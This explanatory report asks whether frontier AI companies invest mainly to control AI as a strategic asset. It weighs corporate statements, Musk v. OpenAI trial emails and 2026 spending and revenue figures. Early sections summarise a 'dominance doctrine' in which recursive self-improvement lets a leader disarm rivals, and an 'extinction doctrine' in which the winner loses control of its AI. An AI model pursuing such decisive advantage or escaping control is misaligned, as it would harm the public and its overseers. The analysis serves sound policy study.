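# Do frontier AI developers treat AI mainly as a strategic asset, and how does that shape investment?

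## What would it mean for a company to treat AI as a strategic asset?

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Together they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. One explanation is that they want to control a capability that will give its holder power over rivals. A simpler one is that they expect to sell a lot of AI. The companies also cite scientific discovery, public benefit and safety. Their reasons affect how much they will keep spending, how fast, and on what.

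OpenAI and Anthropic are independent laboratories with no older business. OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and is still a private company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google, which makes Gemini, and Meta, which makes Muse Spark, are large technology companies that also develop AI but earn their money from other businesses. xAI, which makes Grok, was also independent until it merged with the rocket company SpaceX, which brought it to the stock market, according to TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese profile of the American developers. China has its own contenders, including Alibaba, whose chief executive has named artificial general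 intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people do) as the company's primary objective, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

Much of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train models and run them for users. Spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips is capital expenditure. The company pays up front, but its accounts spread the cost over the asset's useful life. A developer can also rent compute under long contracts, in which case the capital expenditure appears in another company's accounts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion.

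### Three meanings of one phrase

People have long used the word "strategic" loosely. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that when the United States worried about Japanese technology in the 1980s, official figures for trade in high-tech industries included scales and cash registers. When applied to AI, the word has three fairly precise meanings, and evidence that a company treats AI as a strategic asset in one sense may not be evidence that it does so in another.

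Management scholars call something a strategic asset if it lets a firm keep earning more than its competitors. In *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991), Jay Barney set four tests for such a resource: it must be valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace. *VRIO Analysis*, a teaching text from Oregon State University, explains that a valuable and rare resource helps its owner only until other firms obtain it or a close substitute. In *Strategic Assets and Organizational Rent* (1993), Amit and Schoemaker similarly define strategic assets as resources and capabilities that are scarce, specialised and difficult to trade or copy, and whose returns the firm can keep. Their examples include technological capability, fast product development, an installed base of users, and reputation. They add that the factors behind profit in an industry take time to build, that doubling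 the investment will not usually halve that time, and that the investment is largely irreversible.

By these tests, a data centre is a weak candidate because a rival with enough money can buy the same chips. A research team's know-how and a large body of loyal users are stronger candidates, and a trained model may qualify for as long as nobody else can match it. Companies hold strategic assets in this sense to earn what economists call rent, roughly the profit a firm makes because competitors cannot do the same thing. A company that treats AI this way is trying to make money. Nearly every developer would agree that it does so, which makes their agreement of little use in answering whether they treat AI mainly as a strategic asset.

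In statecraft the question is which goods and technologies deserve a government's attention at the highest level. For Ding and Dafoe, an asset is strategic when it carries an externality that is both important and rivalrous. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those making the decision, so that a firm, or a single branch of the armed forces, attends to it less than the nation would want. It is rivalrous when one nation gains from it at the expense of others. They put the theory as a rough formula:

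Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. Nationalization is how far the external effect stays with one nation and does not spread to its rivals; the term does not refer to public ownership here. Because the terms multiply, an asset that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the M240 machine gun, which infantry cannot do without but which needs no special care from the state because most nations can easily build or buy it. A new brewing technique might be hard for latecomers to master and still not be strategic, because beer does little for national power. Basic medical research has large external benefits, but it is not strategic either, because those benefits also reach rival nations.

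They then describe three ways in which an asset can come to qualify:

- The cumulative logic applies where early leaders are hard to catch, because of high entry costs or because skill grows with production. Aircraft engines are the standard case: China's defence firms still trailed the top producers in spite of government support.
- The infrastructure logic applies where a technology improves many other activities and its makers capture only part of the gain. American railroads between 1850 and 1890 moved workers, opened markets for food and let factories grow, and the railroad companies could not charge for all of it.
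- The dependency logic applies where supply is concentrated and an enemy could cut it off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply, and the British blockade stopped the shipments.

Ding and Dafoe judge that all three logics apply to AI, with the infrastructure logic the most central. The logics can conflict. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms made about half of the world's semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Refusing to sell it to China would exploit China's dependence, but it would also give competitors in Europe and Japan more revenue and, with it, cumulative advantage.

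This theory is meant for governments and is hard to apply to companies, because the externality in the formula is the part of the value that a company does not capture. Left to themselves, companies should therefore invest too little in such assets, and Ding and Dafoe expected private investors to struggle to capture most of the gains from AI. Very heavy private investment suggests that developers now expect to keep more of those gains, or that they are investing for other reasons. Even if AI is strategic for the United States, it may not be strategic for OpenAI. Companies also have a commercial reason to call AI strategic. Ding and Dafoe note that the label brings resources and attention from the state, so a company that wanted only revenue might still describe its product in terms of national rivalry.

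Writers on advanced AI often mean something far stronger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 called an advantage decisive when it is "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A state or a company could hold such an advantage. Amadori and colleagues lay out the usual argument for expecting one, which they call the dominance doctrine. On this argument, AI systems eventually do most of the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). A small lead then widens by itself, because the leader's AI is also better at research. The leader applies the same abilities to weapons and industry, until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself.

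The advantage in this argument is always relative to what others have. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superintelligence, treats a military advantage as decisive only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a single step in capability may not be enough. A developer might be able to dominate a rival whose AI was fifteen levels behind, but not one whose AI was one level behind.

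Whether a company is pursuing this prize depends a good deal on what its leaders believe. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with a replacement doctrine, on which AI takes over much human work and speeds up science but leaves the economic and geopolitical order standing. An executive who holds that view would expect AI to win markets but not world dominance. On what they call the extinction doctrine, whoever wins the race loses control of the AI, so no one gains dominance.

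A strategic asset is something a company holds for the advantage over rivals that comes from controlling it, beyond what it earns in sales. This definition best fits what critics and admirers say about AI companies, which usually falls somewhere between ordinary business advantage and world domination. The strategic reading is the claim that frontier developers invest mainly to control AI capability as an asset of this kind. It does not require anyone to believe in a decisive advantage, although anyone who does has a much stronger reason to invest this way.

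### Four motives and one data centre

There are three alternatives to the strategic motive. A company with a commercial motive invests for the profit it expects from selling AI products and services. A company with a mission motive invests to advance scientific knowledge or benefit the public. A company with a safety motive invests, or holds back, to make the arrival of powerful AI less dangerous.

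Suppose a developer announces a data centre costing $50 billion. It might have a commercial reason, which is to serve customers who are already waiting for its models. It might also have a strategic one, which is to train a model that rivals cannot match, using chips that those rivals then cannot have. A research director may want the same chips for drug discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, before arguing against racing, set out a safety reason as well. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them, both as objects of study and as assistants in the work. On that argument, a company that feared AI could build the same data centre as a company that wanted to use AI to dominate the world.

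What a company builds is therefore almost no evidence of its motive. How much it spends is slightly better evidence, but the motives are hard to separate there too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, considers AI systems that could directly replace human workers. Their developer might gain a large economic advantage without making the systems more capable, and could perhaps use that advantage to gain lasting control. In that case, revenue would be a means to power. But businesses at least as often seek a dominant position because it is profitable.

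The one remaining difference between the strategic motive and an ordinary commercial one is that the strategic motive gives weight to a contest prize, meaning what a developer gains by finishing ahead, beyond what it would earn anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finish, which is why nobody speaks of a race for GDP. Ordinary sales have no finish either, and a company that comes second in a growing market can do very well.

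### Where the predictions differ

The motives lead to different conduct in places where a company has to give something up.

| | Strategic motive | Commercial motive | Mission motive | Safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending beyond expected sales | Continues if it extends or protects the capability lead (the margin over rivals' best models) | Stops, apart from errors in the forecast | Continues for research and public uses that will not pay | Goes to safety work; total spending may fall if slower is safer |
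| Release of the strongest models | Keeps them in-house to speed its own research, or shares them with chosen partners | Sells them as soon as they are profitable | Spreads them widely, at low prices or as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run | Waits for test results, even with customers waiting |
| Dealings with rivals | Guards its methods, refuses rivals as customers, blocks distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) | Sells to rivals if they pay enough, and forms alliances that cut costs | Publishes methods and results | Shares safety findings and accepts pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability research |
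| Terms accepted from investors and governments | Pays more for money that leaves control with the company; seeks state help against rivals | Trades control for cheaper money; accepts rules that open markets | Accepts limits on returns and duties to the public | Accepts outside testing and a veto over releases |
| Costly choices | Gives up revenue to keep the lead | Gives up the lead for revenue | Gives up revenue or the lead for knowledge or public benefit | Gives up revenue or the lead to reduce danger |

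Some of these cells are better evidence of strategic treatment than others. Secrecy is weak evidence because any firm with valuable methods guards them, and so is blocking distillation, which protects sales as well as the lead. Refusing a paying customer because it is a rival is more informative, especially if the customer can get nearly the same service elsewhere, because the refusal then costs the company money and protects little revenue. Spending beyond expected sales is hard to use as evidence because outsiders do not see what the company expected. Amit and Schoemaker also describe managers as boundedly rational people working under high uncertainty, and such people can overbuild while seeking only profit.

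### What "mainly" has to mean

A company can have all four motives at once, and several developers profess something close to that. "Mainly" has a usable meaning only when these motives conflict, and the main motive is the one that then prevails. The budget can't be divided up by motive, because when all four are reasons to buy a chip, there is no fact about which one led to the purchase. Counting statements doesn't work either, since executives choose their words for the audience.

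Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar standard to define racing. On their definition, an actor races if its conduct in frontier AI is "primarily driven by" the goal of reaching AGI faster than others. Such an actor therefore prioritizes not slowing itself down and trying to slow its competitors. On the strategic reading, a company must meet much the same standard and must also prioritize the lead over its own sales when the two conflict.

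A decision that gives up one aim for another shows which the developer values more. Suppose a company has a finished model that would sell well, but releasing it would let competitors learn from its outputs. Selling the model would put revenue ahead of the company's lead, while keeping it for the company's own researchers would put the lead first. But a company might also hold a model back because a safety test went badly, which would look the same to outsiders, so its stated reason and what it does with the model in the meantime also matter.

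A costly choice is evidence of a company's priorities only if the company was free to choose otherwise. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" and opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the restriction so that it could assess the model's capabilities. The restriction is therefore better evidence of the government's priorities than of OpenAI's.

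The cost also has to be real. Reputation is on Amit and Schoemaker's list of strategic assets, and a developer that delays a product for safety's sake may be building a reputation that will later attract customers such as banks and hospitals. A laboratory that gives up a year of sales to stay ahead may likewise expect the lead to earn back the lost revenue several times over, which is a long-term commercial motive. The strategic reading is well supported only where the company gives up profit that it does not expect to recover, or refuses a good price for control. Such cases are likely to be rare, and a single one should not count for much.

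People within a company can also have different motives. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation, a type of US company that must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the arrangement, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board. Those nine owe a duty to the mission as foundation directors and to investors as corporation directors. Founders, large shareholders and research staff may each want something different, and their relative influence shifts when the company needs money or a rival pulls ahead. So the main motive can differ between developers and can change within one developer from year to year.

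## What have developers said they are building AI for?

Frontier developers mostly say in public that they are building AI for everyone's benefit. In their early private emails, OpenAI's founders also worried repeatedly about who would control the technology, and soon about how to pay for it. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI because Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, sued it in 2024, and the case made years of emails, diaries and sworn testimony public. Outsiders know much less about its competitors' private reasoning.

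### Published aims

OpenAI's founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), described it as a nonprofit that would advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk largely drafted the mission, according to The Verge's account of the trial exhibits. The announcement also served as a job advertisement, since OpenAI hoped that the goal and the nonprofit structure were what mattered most "to the best in the field". OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", in the wording now on its website. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence from the website as ending "as is possible safely", so OpenAI seems to have edited it since.

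OpenAI's 2018 charter contains two commitments that are hard to reconcile with the view that developers treat AI mainly as a strategic asset. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with another careful project with good values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. Typically, this would apply if the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A developer that wanted the advantages of AGI for itself could not sincerely make that promise. But OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it also insisted in the charter on being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

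*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published eight years later by OpenAI's chief executive, omits the promise to stop and assist. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. He described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, and said that OpenAI was working for the second. He wrote that OpenAI buys huge amounts of compute "while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in universal prosperity. This is clearly a mission motive, but a company buying compute to get ahead of its rivals would also prefer to give that reason. The Decoder read the principles as a justification for business decisions OpenAI had already made.

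Word counts give a rough idea of how OpenAI's language changed. "AGI" appears twelve times in the charter and twice in the 2026 principles, which are longer. "We commit" appears three times in the charter and never in the principles. A press comparison on Index.vn similarly concluded that OpenAI had moved from making its own commitments to offering suggestions to the whole technology industry. Two documents from one company are a small sample, and the changes in wording could reflect either a weaker mission or a more cautious legal department.

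OpenAI makes much the same case to officials. In a letter to California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, OpenAI (2025) presented its planned restructuring as the latest step in nearly a decade of serving its mission. OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with Altman's principles. This consistency is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI also has a strong incentive to be consistent when it needs a regulator's consent.

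The other developers' published aims vary more than one might expect:

- DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, set out in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought it in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that its leaders had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.
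- Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They justified building frontier models mainly on safety grounds, arguing that careful developers should be among the leaders.
- Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the stated purpose of understanding the universe.
- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in his 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* to give everyone an AI that would serve their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating work.
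- Microsoft relied for years on OpenAI's models. When it set up its own superintelligence team in 2025, the team's head, Mustafa Suleyman, spoke of AI that serves people and stays under their control, and also of Microsoft's need to be self-sufficient.

Suleyman's second reason is the only one listed here that is openly about the company's own position. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been similarly open under oath about why the company first looked at OpenAI. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts his testimony from the unsealed court files, in which he said he had been dissatisfied with Microsoft's progress in AI, both in absolute terms and compared with competitors.

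Executives give investors a more commercial account. MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an investor's blog post, quotes Zuckerberg telling shareholders that AI was already improving Meta's apps and advertising, and that personal agents and sales to businesses would follow. The blogger notes that revenue from agents and business sales was nascent at best. Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which trails the leading developers, said that having its own model gave Amazon more control over costs, priorities and speed. The blogger suspects that founders such as Zuckerberg really want "relevance", meaning access to future products that only companies at the frontier will be able to build. This is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one, and such a motive falls between a strategic one and a very long-term commercial one. Executives have reason to talk about returns when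 addressing shareholders and about humanity when addressing recruits, so neither account is enough to dismiss the other.

### Someone other than Google

The idea for OpenAI appears in an email that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk in May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court record. Altman thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wrote that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

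Musk was receptive because he feared Google's laboratory, DeepMind, in particular. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a competitor, though, and DeepMind's negotiations with Google suggest that its own leaders were uneasy about leaving such a technology to one company.

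OpenAI's private and public statements differ more sharply on openness. Three weeks after the founding announcement, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in a blog post to show that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The quotation in the post's main text left out the parenthesis that came next, which TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quoted from the full email. In it, Sutskever said that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". The email shows that OpenAI published research partly to hire people, although outsiders took the publishing as a sign of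 its mission. It does not show that the mission was a pretence, because Sutskever still expected everyone to benefit.

OpenAI's founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

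### The 2017 dispute over control

The shortfall mattered once the researchers learned how much computing they needed. While building a system to play the video game Dota in early 2017, they found that progress depended on running very large experiments quickly. In July, Sutskever emailed Musk a plan, which OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to have the best AI results every year. He proposed going from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000 as soon as possible, then raising hardware spending exponentially, although he thought AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips designed by the start-up Cerebras, which he thought could put it far ahead of the competition.

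Sutskever's interest in the Cerebras chips was almost purely strategic. He valued them partly because nobody else would have them, and he said nothing about selling anything. He wanted the advantage for the chance to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", and saw the lead as a means of making AGI turn out well. Nine days later, Musk forwarded a news article about China's AI ambitions as another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a path from nonprofit to for-profit company and eventually to government project.

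By that summer the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but they disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to sixteen members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

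Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but on September 20 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that he did. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They also could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

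Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. In early 2018, he proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla, and when the others refused, he left.

The founders turned Musk down even though OpenAI needed billions and was losing a rich and famous backer. This supports the claim that they cared who controlled AGI, but the support is weakened because, by accepting, they would also have lost their own independence and perhaps their fortunes. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes private notes from the same month in which Brockman wrote that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

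### Diaries, depositions and a missed deadline

Brockman's notes are unusual evidence because he wrote them for himself. Altman's 2015 email, by contrast, went to a potential donor who already feared Google, which gave Altman a reason to mention Google. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions". When a lawyer questioned him about this years later, he testified that he had mainly considered whether OpenAI could achieve its mission, and that the billion dollars was a secondary consideration that "definitely mattered". During the trial he put the value of his stake at about $30 billion.

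Brockman also expressed moral doubts in the same diary. He wrote that if he and Sutskever told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then set up a "b-corp" (a public benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie", and that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's conditions, so nobody lied to him, and that Musk and his staff knew which structure the two men preferred. It also published the diary's list of options in order of preference: a b-corp with suitable control, a nonprofit with plenty of funding, or quitting to start something else. This suggests that Brockman wanted the money but would have carried on without it, provided the nonprofit could pay for the research.

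These documents are also selective, since each side published what helped its case. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting in 2017 that OpenAI stay an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". Call notes released by OpenAI show that he was discussing how to turn the nonprofit into a company of that kind, and that he thought it "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground while doing so. A few months later, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". Under that heading he listed trying to remain a nonprofit, doing more on safety, and refusing to risk destroying the world in a close race. Both men seem to have believed in the principle and also noticed that it was useful.

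The court did not determine what OpenAI's leaders really wanted. Musk asked it to unwind the for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The claim against Microsoft also failed. Even a ruling on the merits might have revealed little about motive. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg before the trial that donors who dislike what a charity does later can normally only stop giving, unless someone lied to get the donation.

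Altman testified that he and the others had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. A defendant would be expected to say so, but his colleagues' emails from 2017 support his account. In a message that also questioned his motives, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control "while Sam stood his ground".

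### Why keeping up with a rival can be a public aim

OpenAI's founders at first wanted to stop others from controlling AI, and in particular did not want Google to be alone at the frontier. Musk gave the same reason when he left in 2018, telling the staff that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself at Tesla. By the time he founded xAI in 2023, he also wanted to challenge OpenAI. Shortly before incorporating xAI, he signed a public letter calling for a pause in the development of giant AI models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked at the trial why he had not disclosed his plans, Musk said the letter was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Anthropic's founders likewise left an existing laboratory to start one they trusted more, and each new laboratory added to the competition.

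This defensive motive is strategic because its success depends on relative position. A laboratory far behind the leader cannot stop the leader from controlling AGI, so it has to spend roughly as much as the leader, whatever its own sales. Musk's advice to OpenAI in December 2018 followed this logic. He wrote that without far more resources, OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant compared with Google, and concluded, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He based the figure on Google's resources and did not mention customers.

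Wanting to prevent any one laboratory from dominating AI is also a public-interest motive, because if having several laboratories does prevent this, people who own no shares in them benefit too. Someone can sincerely want this and also want their own company to lead. The two motives imply different behavior once there are several strong developers. A company that only wanted to prevent a monopoly could then relax a little and should not mind new entrants, while a company that wanted the lead for itself would try to keep them out.

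In 2022 OpenAI's leaders were trying to keep competitors out. That October, Altman proposed to his board that OpenAI release a language model about as capable as its GPT-3 for anyone to run at home, before the start-up Stability AI or someone else did. In the email, which Willison (2026) reproduced from the trial evidence, he wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Altman was therefore recommending an open release, normally a sign of a mission motive, partly to keep funding from competitors. Sutskever worried in a text message that OpenAI was not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, objected to rushing out a model just because Stability was about to release one. She preferred to bring the technology to as many people as possible, which she thought would also help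 OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. That same month Altman suggested that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back its competitors.

Ordinary companies also try to hinder smaller competitors, and an AI developer could argue that having fewer competitors would make the race less reckless. Nobody made that argument in the messages now public. In February 2023, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had ensured that "neither google nor anyone else" was on a path to unilateral control over AGI. If he believed that, OpenAI had already largely achieved its defensive aim of preventing such control, so that aim cannot explain why it had tried to hinder much smaller companies four months earlier.

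## Can expected sales explain the spending?

If developers invest mainly for profit, the sales they can reasonably expect should be large enough to pay for what they are building. Outsiders could check this much better in 2026 than before, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. The accounts help settle whether a company that cared only about profit could have made the same decisions, though they don't show what managers expected.

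### The four largest spenders

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta build data centres for themselves, and the first three also rent capacity to other developers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their capital expenditure every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. By October they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

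| Company | Expected 2026 spending, as of January | Expected 2026 spending, as of October | Spent in July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |

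Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, because they have begun telling investors that spending will rise much further.

The four companies now put most of their spare cash into this spending. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

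These figures can be consistent with profitable investment. A company pays for a data centre up front and collects the income over many years, so free cash flow drops whenever spending grows quickly, even if every project eventually makes money. Andy Jassy told investors that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could grow by more than 40 percent a year in 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. He admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. His forecast is optimistic, but it is about sales, and Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence in its remarks to investors that quarter.

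The cloud companies also report that they cannot build fast enough to serve every paying customer, which is about the best commercial reason to build more. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

Much of this demand, though, comes from other AI developers. Cloud companies publish their backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone must pay at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. These contracts give the three companies a sound reason to build, but the contracts are only as reliable as Anthropic's own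 sales. A large backlog is therefore weak evidence that the people and businesses who finally use AI will pay enough for it.

### What one year's spending has to earn

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much is enough. Suppose a company spends an amount C on equipment that lasts L years, and its investors require a yearly return r. Then:

Operating cash needed each year ≈ C/L + rC

The first term recovers the cost of the equipment over its life, and the second pays investors a return. For the four companies, C is about $730 billion. If the equipment lasts five years and the return is 10 percent, the companies need $146 billion plus $73 billion, or about $219 billion, a year for five years.

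The formula is slightly too harsh, because it charges a return on the full cost every year even though the owner gets some of the money back as time goes on. The standard formula for a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments, C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L), corrects for this and gives $193 billion. The assumed life matters more than the choice of formula:

| Useful life | Simple formula | Equal instalments |
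|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $316 billion | $294 billion |
| 5 years | $219 billion | $193 billion |
| 6 years | $195 billion | $168 billion |
| 10 years | $146 billion | $119 billion |

Alphabet's figures suggest an asset life somewhat above five years. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. If all four companies had the same mix and the buildings lasted twenty years, the simple formula would give about $165 billion. But chips can become uneconomic long before they break. If new chips were so much better that three-year-old ones earned almost nothing, the figure would be near the top of the table.

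Some of the spending is not for AI. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and the remaining 35 percent went to Amazon's other businesses. If that share holds for the whole year, about $77 billion of the $730 billion is for businesses other than the cloud. Excluding it lowers the five-year figure from $219 billion to about $196 billion. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. Meta uses some AI chips to choose advertisements, which already makes money.

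Operating cash is what is left of sales after electricity, staff and other running costs, so sales have to be larger. If half of each dollar of sales were left over, $219 billion of operating cash would require about $438 billion of sales. That would cover only the spending in 2026, and another trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would require a further $300 billion of operating cash a year.

Present sales of frontier AI are well below that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at $105 billion in August 2026. Even if all of it had reached the owners of the data centres as profit, it would have covered less than half of what they need under the five-year assumption. The cloud companies also have many other customers. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled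 in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent. Still, the commercial case for the 2026 spending has to rest on future growth.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic is the best evidence that such growth can happen. Parekh, citing the prospectus, gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone.

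Compute is Anthropic's largest cost, and for years it cost far more than customers paid. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Together with the figures in the prospectus, this gives the following:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
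|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | about $944 million | $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.59 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters covered by the original prospectus, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

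Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the operating margin before stock-based pay and the charitable charges fell from 19 to 15 percent, and that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Anthropic paid a premium for roughly half of its compute that quarter while the prices it charged were falling, and it still made money by its own adjusted measure. A company might pay such a premium to serve customers who are already waiting or to keep its research on schedule, and the accounts are consistent with either explanation.

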